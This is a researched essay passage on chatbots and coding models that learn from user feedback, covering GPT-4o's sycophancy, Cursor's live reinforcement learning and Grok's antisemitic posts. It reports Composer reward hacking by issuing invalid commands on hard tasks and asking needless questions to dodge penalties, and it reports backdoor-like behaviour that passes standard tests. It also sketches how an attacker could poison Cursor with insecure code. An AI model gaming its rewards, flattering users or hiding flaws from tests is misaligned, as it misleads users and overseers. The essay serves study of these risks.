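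Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The models' scores for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, the scores were the same as before training. The result resembles a backdoor, though nobody put it there deliberately. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. A model that flattered only a few vulnerable people might therefore have passed the kind of sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked.

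Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and some of their settings were artificial. They argued that the results matter as long as a small share of real people sometimes reward harmful replies, which seems likely. Their experiments don't show how often this happens in a commercial chatbot, where feedback is only one of several signals.

### How much people really prefer agreement

A later study suggests that people reward flattery less than the GPT-4o episode implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined about 42,000 choices people made between chatbot replies. They distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is good service, from agreeing with one who is wrong.

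In each of three datasets, people more often picked the more agreeable of two replies, but the two were usually about equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played users, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate.

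For false claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. People in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The Chatbot Arena result fits the suspicion that people are poor judges of replies to their own messages. But the datasets also differ in their users and subjects, and the researchers did not train a model on the choices.

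Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a model can also become more sycophantic without user feedback. They trained a small Llama model using scores from another language model, which followed written rules about values such as supportiveness. Under the rules for social harmony, the scoring model was instructed to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained under 20 such sets of rules wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to increase sycophancy.

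They also tested the effect of giving a model a description of the user. A one-paragraph profile just before the question increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had updated. The profiles were invented, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Still, the result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory and is another reason not to blame the thumbs data for everything that went wrong in April.

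### What filters against trolls would have caught

Ju and colleagues' filters for BlenderBot 3 looked for users whose ratings repeatedly contradicted a model's predictions. On ChatGPT, such a filter might have caught someone who kept giving a thumbs up to abuse. But it would have kept most of the votes for flattery, because those users were honestly reporting what they liked and many others agreed with them. It might even have made the problem worse, because the few users who gave flattery a thumbs down would have looked unreliable. Most of the BlenderBot 3 filters also made things worse when used against gaslight trolls.

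Checking the replies instead of the users works somewhat better. Williams and colleagues had a second language model discard conversations in which the chatbot's reply was harmful, however highly the user had rated it. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, it could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that the filter let through.

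Han and colleagues had a related problem. Their reward model gave proper refusals low scores, because people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. A safety classifier would also have had little reason to block flattery, such as the compliment about a soggy cereal café.

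Another approach, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the invented example, with approval counting for 50%, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the flattering reply's score to 0.60, the same as the accurate one's, and the chance of flattery would stay at 50%. The developer would need a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong and whether the reply agrees. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their penalty in training.

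### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI said it was changing how it collected and used feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs. In the second, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
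- It would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before release.
- It would give more weight to the impressions of people who had talked to the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The planned sycophancy tests and the power to block a release address the failure most directly. Early trials with volunteers may help less, since the people in the A/B test liked the flattering version.

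In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional ideas. Experts told the *Times* it was safer, but some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures on which HH had done best in April.

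## Cursor's coding models, retrained from users' actions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained some of its models several times a day on users' responses to them. This is much closer to the constant learning that people attribute to Tay than anything Meta did with BlenderBot 3. But Cursor's users are programmers at work, and the models learn from what these users do with a piece of code, such as keeping or rejecting it.

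### The two training cycles

Cursor's Tab feature uses a model to predict a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore. Jackson and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor releases a version of Tab, records which suggestions people accept, turns these choices into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then repeats the process with the new version. In September 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. At average traffic, Tab would receive 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though many would not lead to a suggestion.

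Composer, Cursor's other model, is an agent. A programmer describes a problem, and Composer works on it in several steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor retrained the model. Each cycle took about five hours and used billions of tokens from people's sessions. The editor recorded how users responded, and Cursor converted this into rewards and updated the weights. The company then tested the new version and released it if it had not become significantly worse.

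Cursor calls its work on Tab "online" reinforcement learning, but neither model changes from one keystroke to the next, so this is very fast batch retraining.

### When to show a suggestion

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so Tab should show nothing when nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate program to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot in 2022, found that the program used 11 pieces of information, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Jackson and Jain wanted the Tab model itself to learn when a suggestion was worth showing.

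They explain their reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants Tab to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing it than by showing nothing. It does better by showing nothing when the chance is 10%, because the suggestion would earn −0.15 on average. Cursor could make Tab more cautious by changing the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The suggestion with a 40% chance would then earn −0.1 on average, so training would discourage it.

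Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for Tab's ability to jump to another part of the code and suggest more changes there.

By Cursor's own figures, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would have made 790, and they would have accepted about 303 and rejected 487 instead of 700. Almost all of the improvement came from interrupting programmers less often. Cursor had trained the model to raise the acceptance rate, so the result doesn't show whether programmers wrote better software or finished it sooner.

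### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in this case is the Tab model. The method calculates the change to the weights from this formula:

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's suggestion, and R is the reward for that suggestion. π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s. ∇ is the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many cases. A positive reward therefore moves the weights towards making the suggestion more likely, and a negative reward towards making it less likely.

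The formula works only if the average covers suggestions from the version that Cursor is updating. Researchers call such data on-policy. Suppose a version of Tab suggests too many comments, and programmers reject most of them. Training on those rejections makes the model suggest fewer. If Cursor kept reusing the same rejections, training would keep reducing comments even after the model had stopped making the bad suggestions, and it might start to withhold good ones too. Jackson and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh, writing that older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

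Cursor has to release a new version to find out how people respond to it, so the method favours short cycles. But a developer worried about data poisoning would want time to inspect the data. Meta could study the BlenderBot 3 conversations for months because it had no live model due for an update. Jackson and Jain said their cycle was already fast for the industry and that they could still make it much faster.

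### What real users add

Cursor does much of Composer's training without live users. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the model further on code, then in simulated Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task, and Cursor adjusted its weights according to the quality of the solutions.

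Jackson and colleagues argued that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes figure out that it is running in a fake environment.

The company measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. It reported that Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and that the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues did not give the number of users, the margins of error or the original rates. They also did not say whether the first two figures were relative changes or percentage points.

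These gains are modest. On CursorBench, the company's own coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3% and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%. The technical report credits that improvement to training on code and in simulated sessions. The two sets of figures measure different things, but they suggest that Cursor used live feedback to refine a model that had learned most of its skills from other training.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

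Training can raise a model's reward in ways its developers never intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for simple code might split it into needlessly small functions. Jackson and colleagues described two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved the commands that Composer writes to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, so these commands received no penalty. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a valid attempt was likely to receive a negative reward, so training made invalid commands more common on difficult tasks. Tab learns to withhold doubtful suggestions for the same reason, but Cursor did not want Composer to avoid attempting tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as bad examples.

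In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid losing points for a bad edit by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues did not explain the new reward in detail or report how many people had used the overcautious versions.

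As with GPT-4o's flattery, neither problem required a hostile user. Jackson and colleagues argued that live training does have an advantage over simulation here. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will object. If the reward truly captures what users want, they argued, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

That condition is doubtful. People gave GPT-4o's flattering version good ratings, and OpenAI's reward captured their approval well enough. Programmers can judge quality better because they can run the code and see whether it works. But code with a security flaw may also run well, and a programmer who hasn't spotted the flaw will keep it. Cursor also seems to have found the problem with unnecessary questions through its own monitoring rather than from user complaints.

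Simulated training has produced similar faults. Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments and at times used no tools except the terminal, so Cursor added rewards to discourage these habits. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor warned that training on these tasks had led to more reward hacking, which it found with automated monitoring tools.

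### What Tay's trolls could do to Cursor

A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion from Cursor has to remove the bad code later, so most users give fairly honest signals just by doing their jobs, without rating anything. People who abused Tay were entertained and got screenshots of the results, and BlenderBot 3's users had much less reason than programmers to be careful about what they gave a thumbs up.

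Someone who wanted to plant security flaws in other people's software would have a stronger motive to cheat. Hillel and colleagues found it much easier to teach a model insecure code through votes than to teach it invented facts. An attacker could accept a flawed suggestion from Tab and delete it a moment later. Composer might be harder to manipulate if its rewards depend on whether an edit stays in the code, but an attacker could leave the edit in a project that nobody uses.

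Tay's replies appeared on Twitter, where each time trolls got it to say something offensive, more people joined in. Cursor shows its output to the programmer using it, and perhaps to colleagues on the same project. A troll who got it to suggest an insult would have no audience and probably wouldn't know whether the trick had affected anyone else. But if a poisoned model suggested flawed code and the programmer missed the flaw, it could end up in software used by people who had never heard of Cursor.

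The two systems also differ in what a user can teach them. If Tay learned from its users, it did so by reusing their words. Cursor scores the model's output, so the model has to suggest a line of code before a user can reward it. Since Tab bases its suggestions on the surrounding code, an attacker could fill a file with examples of a flaw until Tab suggested the same flaw, then accept the suggestion. Hillel and colleagues' attack worked in much the same way.

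Microsoft never said whether it tested anything Tay might have learned before the bot used it. Cursor tests each new version of Composer on CursorBench, among other tests. CursorBench tasks come from the company's own engineers' sessions and have short, often vague instructions. In the median task, the correct solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor scores code quality and the model's efficiency as well as whether the solution works. It has separate tests for habits such as editing code when the user only asked a question.

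These tests should catch a version that is worse at programming overall. They may not catch one that inserts a flaw only in certain circumstances, because poisoned models in several experiments kept nearly the same scores on standard tests. Jackson and Jain did not describe any tests that a new version of Tab had to pass before release.

Cursor's volume of data offers some protection, because one person's choices are a tiny part of each batch. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the total, at least for backdoors. A company could limit how much any one account affects an update, or filter out suspicious accounts. Neither of Cursor's posts on live training mentions data poisoning or says whether the company does either of these things, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to poison the models. Pranksters have much less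 reason to target Cursor than they had with Tay, but a patient attacker with a financial motive would be harder to defend against.

### Outside tests and later changes

Independent tests of Cursor's models do not show how much live training helps, because they compare finished products. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task in Cursor's command-line tool, while Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, averaged 8.8 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8 set to medium reasoning. To measure the effect of live training, an outsider would need two copies of the same model, only one of which had learned from users.

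Other developers can build a similar cycle with open-source software, as RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates. A coding assistant suggests completions, and the system trains on whether the user accepts them. The developers then run an A/B test and release the new version only if its acceptance rate is higher than the old one's. A test that measures only acceptance would miss flaws in the completions users accept. The paper does not establish how many commercial products use this method.

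SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and merged the two companies' product and model teams, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cursor trained one of its newer models, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Cursor's announcement of the model, says the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers worked with coding agents. Users' sessions therefore still contributed to training, but the announcement does not mention updates every few hours, and it is unclear whether Cursor has continued them.

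Longer tasks could make such updates harder. For Grok 4.7, Cursor put more emphasis on problems that take many hours. When Jackson and colleagues described Composer's live training, users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but the team expected future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Cursor would then have fewer responses to learn from, though each might be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

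## How AI companies use conversations now, and what Tay and BlenderBot 3 contributed

The companies behind the most popular chatbots also train on what people type, but none of them claims to change a chatbot's weights while the public talks to it. Tay may be one reason for this caution, but the companies had other reasons, some of them older than Tay.

### Whose conversations the companies use

In September 2026, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* compared the main chatbots and found that all their makers trained on consumers' conversations by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on the conversations of people who have not opted out. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree to share it.

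In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its policy on training with users' chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of people who switched a setting on, and now it could use anyone's unless they switched it off. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes these more gently as chats that "you allow us to use". The company did ask existing users to accept or decline the new terms. If users leave the setting on, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

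Google's Gemini app used to have one setting for both chat history and AI training, so users who opted out of training also lost their history. Google announced separate settings in November 2026 in *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app*. Training stays on until the user turns it off, according to UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*, and opting out covers only later chats.

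The law where a person lives makes a large difference to how companies use their data. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on people's questions to its chatbot and gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their public data. Engadget found that people in the EU and the UK could object to training, while Americans could not opt out. Microsoft does not train on the chats of Copilot users in Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. It also leaves out people who are under 18 or have not signed in.

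Rating a reply can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* from August 2026, feedback from someone who had switched training off could make the last 24 hours of their chats available for training. A person who gives a thumbs down to a bad answer about an illness may therefore also hand over their medical details.

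These policies let the companies use conversations, but they don't show how many the companies select or how much those affect a model.

### What happens to a conversation before training

The filters the companies describe mainly protect privacy. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and uses automated tools to remove or disguise sensitive details. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and addresses, and blurs faces in uploaded images. None of these steps would remove an insult against a religious group, because it contains no personal information.

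Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content and applies what it calls safety safeguards, and Microsoft refers to "rigorous content filtering". Neither explains what its filters look for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content and spam among the things OpenAI removes, but the list applies to text from the public internet. OpenAI may filter chats just as carefully, but outsiders can't check.

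They also can't tell whether any of the companies looks for people who repeatedly send bad material, as Ju and colleagues did in their study of trolls and helpers. Anthropic's separation of chats from user IDs could make such people harder to find, unless the company keeps some other record of which chats came from the same person.

Google also has human reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In these cases the user supplies the question, and a trained reviewer decides what a good answer looks like.

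Hostile conversations can still help train programs to block abuse, even though a chatbot shouldn't imitate them. Anthropic may use chats that it has flagged for safety review to train the models that detect violations of its rules. Google lists updating its safety classifiers among the reasons it processes people's chats. Xu and colleagues found with BlenderBot 3x that examples from the public made a classifier much better at recognising unsafe messages.

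### Whether anyone updates weights live

None of the five companies says in these policies that its chatbot's weights change during conversations. Meta comes closest to suggesting it, writing that it adds data to its collections on a "rolling, ongoing basis" and that people's interactions allow "continuous improvement". But a company can add to a dataset every day and train a new model on it only once a year. Meta caused the same confusion in 2022 when it described BlenderBot 3 as a bot that "continually learns".

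The policies are written for consumers and give no training schedules, so they don't show how often companies retrain their chatbots. A company could retrain part of its chatbot every few hours, as Cursor did with its coding models, without contradicting its policy.

The rules on opting out reflect how hard it is to remove something from a model's weights. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but opting out does not undo past training. Google likewise does not remove chats that its staff have already reviewed and included in training data.

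### Memory as a separate setting

Many chatbots now have a memory feature, which users can easily mistake for training. Copilot's memory is on by default in most countries and saves details such as a person's name, interests and goals for use in later conversations. Microsoft lets people keep memory on while opting out of training. Google also has a separate setting for Gemini's memory.

A user can make Gemini stop drawing on a past chat by deleting it. Microsoft's users can edit or delete individual memories.

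Keeping each user's memories separate also limits what a troll can do. Microsoft promises never to share one person's Copilot conversations with other users, so a troll who got Copilot to remember an insult should see it repeated only in their own chats. Microsoft also tries to stop Copilot from personalising its replies based on a person's race, health or political views.

In Europe and the UK, Google cites the user's consent as its legal ground for memory, but for training it cites what the law calls a legitimate interest. This does not require consent but may give people a right to object.

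### Documents that name Tay

The clearest written link between Tay and a later design choice is in the BlenderBot 3 report. Shuster and colleagues used Tay as their example of what can happen when some of the people teaching a bot are hostile. They wanted learning methods that could withstand such people, and Ju and colleagues developed the troll filters for that purpose. Tay therefore helped motivate research on choosing whom a chatbot should learn from. Shuster and colleagues also say in a footnote that they train in batches, but they give no reason there and do not mention Tay.

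Tay's contribution is less direct. Microsoft drew on Tay for the catalogue of attacks that became MITRE's ATLAS. But the company's 2018 guidelines for bot makers contain little about training, and Zo, the bot that replaced Tay, still learned from people.

Microsoft later returned to the idea with Copilot. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, the company explained that its models could learn "colloquial phrases or local references" from people's conversations. It had hoped to get much the same from Tay's young American users. The main differences were in the safeguards. Microsoft promised to remove identifying details, let people opt out, and wait at least 15 days after telling them about the opt-out before it began training.

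Peter Lee of Microsoft and Joelle Pineau of Meta both defended public trials after their companies' bots caused offence. In the response that Meyer quoted, Pineau described the trials as a way to close the remaining gap "before such systems can be productionized". Neither concluded that a chatbot should not learn from the public.

No executive or engineer at the five companies appears to have publicly given Tay as the reason for keeping a chatbot's weights fixed. Engineers may have had Tay in mind without writing it down, and companies seldom publish their reasons for not doing something. Without such a statement, the claim that Tay changed the industry's training methods rests largely on the order of events.

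### InstructGPT's use of customers' prompts

The order of events is also evidence against crediting BlenderBot 3. Meta chose batch retraining before it released the bot, so the trouble that followed cannot explain the choice. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in January 2022, more than six months before BlenderBot 3's release. Shuster and colleagues cited InstructGPT as an example of learning from people's rankings of possible replies.

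*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on a test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might use their data for training. The company did not use prompts from customers' finished products. It removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and filtered the training prompts for personal information.

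OpenAI then hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate these answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.
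3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to earn higher scores from the reward model.

A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model learns to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher score.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

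InstructGPT learned from customers in a much narrower way than people imagine Tay did. A customer who typed an insult might have added a prompt to the collection, but a contractor would have decided how the model should answer it. The limit of 200 prompts per customer also restricted how much any one person could contribute. OpenAI didn't need to identify trolls for either safeguard to work. But the contractors had a great deal of influence, because the model learned their preferences, which might differ from those of the customers who wrote the prompts.

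Tay came almost six years before InstructGPT, so it could have influenced OpenAI. But developers were training neural chatbots offline before Tay. In 2015, for example, Google trained one on a fixed collection of film subtitles. Most developers of such models therefore had no live learning to give up when Tay failed.

### Losing earlier skills

Developers also had a technical reason to be wary of constant updates, because training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones.

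A chatbot that learned from each message in turn would face a similar problem. If thousands of people spent an evening discussing a football match, training on their messages would push its weights towards football and could make it worse at arithmetic, even if nobody behaved badly. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, as Xu and colleagues did when they trained BlenderBot 3x. This is easier with a large batch than with a single message.

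OpenAI met a milder form of the problem with InstructGPT. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French to English. To limit the loss, OpenAI changed what the training rewarded. In simplified form, the new objective was:

r − β log(p/p₀) + γ log q

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and p₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning. β and γ set how much the second and last terms count. The second term discourages large changes. If the model has become ten times as likely to give an answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. In the last term, q is the probability the model gives to a passage from GPT-3's original training text, so this term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary writing.

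The change recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. OpenAI could measure the loss only because it had a fixed model to test and an earlier version to compare it with.

### Testing and cost

Miller and colleagues objected to Tay on the grounds that tests before release are less useful if the software keeps changing afterwards. This objection matters more now because companies run many such tests and outside researchers often repeat them. Releasing fixed versions also makes it easier to reverse a mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

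A company that constantly updated its model would have to keep rerunning its tests. Cursor did this with Composer, but Composer is a coding model and has a narrower job than a general chatbot.

Cost is another reason, though probably a weaker one. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of BlenderBot 3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, and a busy service runs many copies of its model at once. If each copy learned from its own conversations, the copies would become different, and people would get different answers depending on which one they reached. To keep the copies the same, the company would have to combine the changes and send them to every copy. But developers can save computing power by adjusting only a small set of extra weights, and Cursor's updates every few hours show that a company can afford frequent retraining when it expects enough benefit.

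These problems would exist even if every user were polite. Tay may have made developers more cautious, but they would have had good reasons to release fixed versions anyway.

### Lee Luda and private messages

Privacy is another reason for developers to delay. In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. Hundreds of thousands of people talked to it. The company suspended the bot within three weeks, in January 2021, after it made hateful remarks about lesbians and other minorities and people accused the company of misusing private messages.

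Scatter Lab had collected the messages through two earlier apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations to estimate how much they liked each other. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop Luda. The company had not removed or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Luda took its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so it could repeat a stranger's private words exactly.

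The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services. The regulator decided that people who signed up to analyse their relationships could not have expected this to include a chatbot. In April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000).

The press coverage of Luda resembled that of Tay, but the cause was different. Luda's sentences were written before its launch, and most of the people who wrote them had never talked to the bot. They presumably meant no harm, but a message that is harmless between partners can be damaging when a program sends it to someone else.

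Removing personal details takes time, so a developer that wants to protect privacy needs a delay between collecting a message and letting it affect replies to other people. This is still true when a company trains a model on messages instead of storing them to reuse as replies. Microsoft tests its models and builds filters to stop them from reproducing their training data, which suggests that they sometimes do.

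### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

A chatbot with fixed weights can still fail in public as Tay did. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), posted antisemitic messages on X (formerly Twitter). It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with an account that had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in a flood, Grok named Hitler.

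Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software that prepared Grok's context, saying that the language model itself was not the cause. The update had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been online, and had brought back some old instructions. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging.

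The explanation fits how Grok worked on X. When someone mentioned Grok under a post, the system put the company's instructions and the thread's earlier posts into the model's context. If those posts were hateful, an instruction to reflect their tone made a hateful reply more likely. According to xAI, Grok followed the thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. In a friendlier thread, the same model with the same instructions could give an ordinary reply.

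Users' posts therefore steered Grok without needing to change its weights. But xAI's instructions were part of the context in every thread, so by changing them the company changed how Grok behaved towards everyone at once. A user's messages in a single thread could not do this.

Some early reports focused on a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's published instructions a few days before the posts. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. The company removed the line on 8 July but blamed other instructions in its apology. Outsiders cannot measure how much each instruction contributed.

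The instructions also cannot explain where Grok got its antisemitic material. An instruction can bring out such ideas only if the model learned them in training or they appear in the posts it is answering. Engadget found in 2026 that X enrolled every account in Grok's training by default, covering public posts and conversations with the bot. People on X may therefore have contributed to the material long before July 2025. If they did, it was because xAI chose to train on what they wrote. There is no evidence that trolls retrained Grok during those 16 hours.

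### A joke that came back through search

A smaller incident a week later came closer to the popular story about Tay. xAI had just released a new model, Grok 4, which had no surname. When people asked what its surname was, it searched the internet, found the widely shared posts about "MechaHitler" and sometimes answered with that name.

Grok's posts in earlier conversations thus affected its answers to people who asked a harmless question in a new one. MITRE's entry on Tay describes this effect, but nobody has been able to confirm that it occurred with Tay. Grok's weights did not need to change, because search brought the joke into the model's context.

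The training settings on X would not have prevented this, because they control whether the company can train on a person's posts. A search can still find any public page, including a news report about the bot. xAI said it had changed Grok's instructions to deal with the problem.

### How far the comparison with Tay holds

Like Tay, Grok posted directly to a social network without anyone checking each post, and users could copy the messages that got a shocking reply. Tay's "repeat after me" function and Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post both gave users too much control over what the bots posted.

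Grok, however, wrote many of its antisemitic sentences itself instead of repeating users' words, sometimes in response to only a leading question. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's behaviour, while xAI admitted that its own update had made Grok more likely to follow extremist posts. Grok had been replying to people on X for months before that update, so public exposure alone cannot explain the sudden change.

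The companies' remedies differed too. Microsoft never relaunched Tay. xAI traced the fault to its bot's instructions, so it could remove them and keep the same weights. It also promised to publish the new instructions for outsiders to inspect. To catch the problem before release, xAI could have tested the update on a set of hateful threads and compared the replies with those the bot gave under the old instructions.
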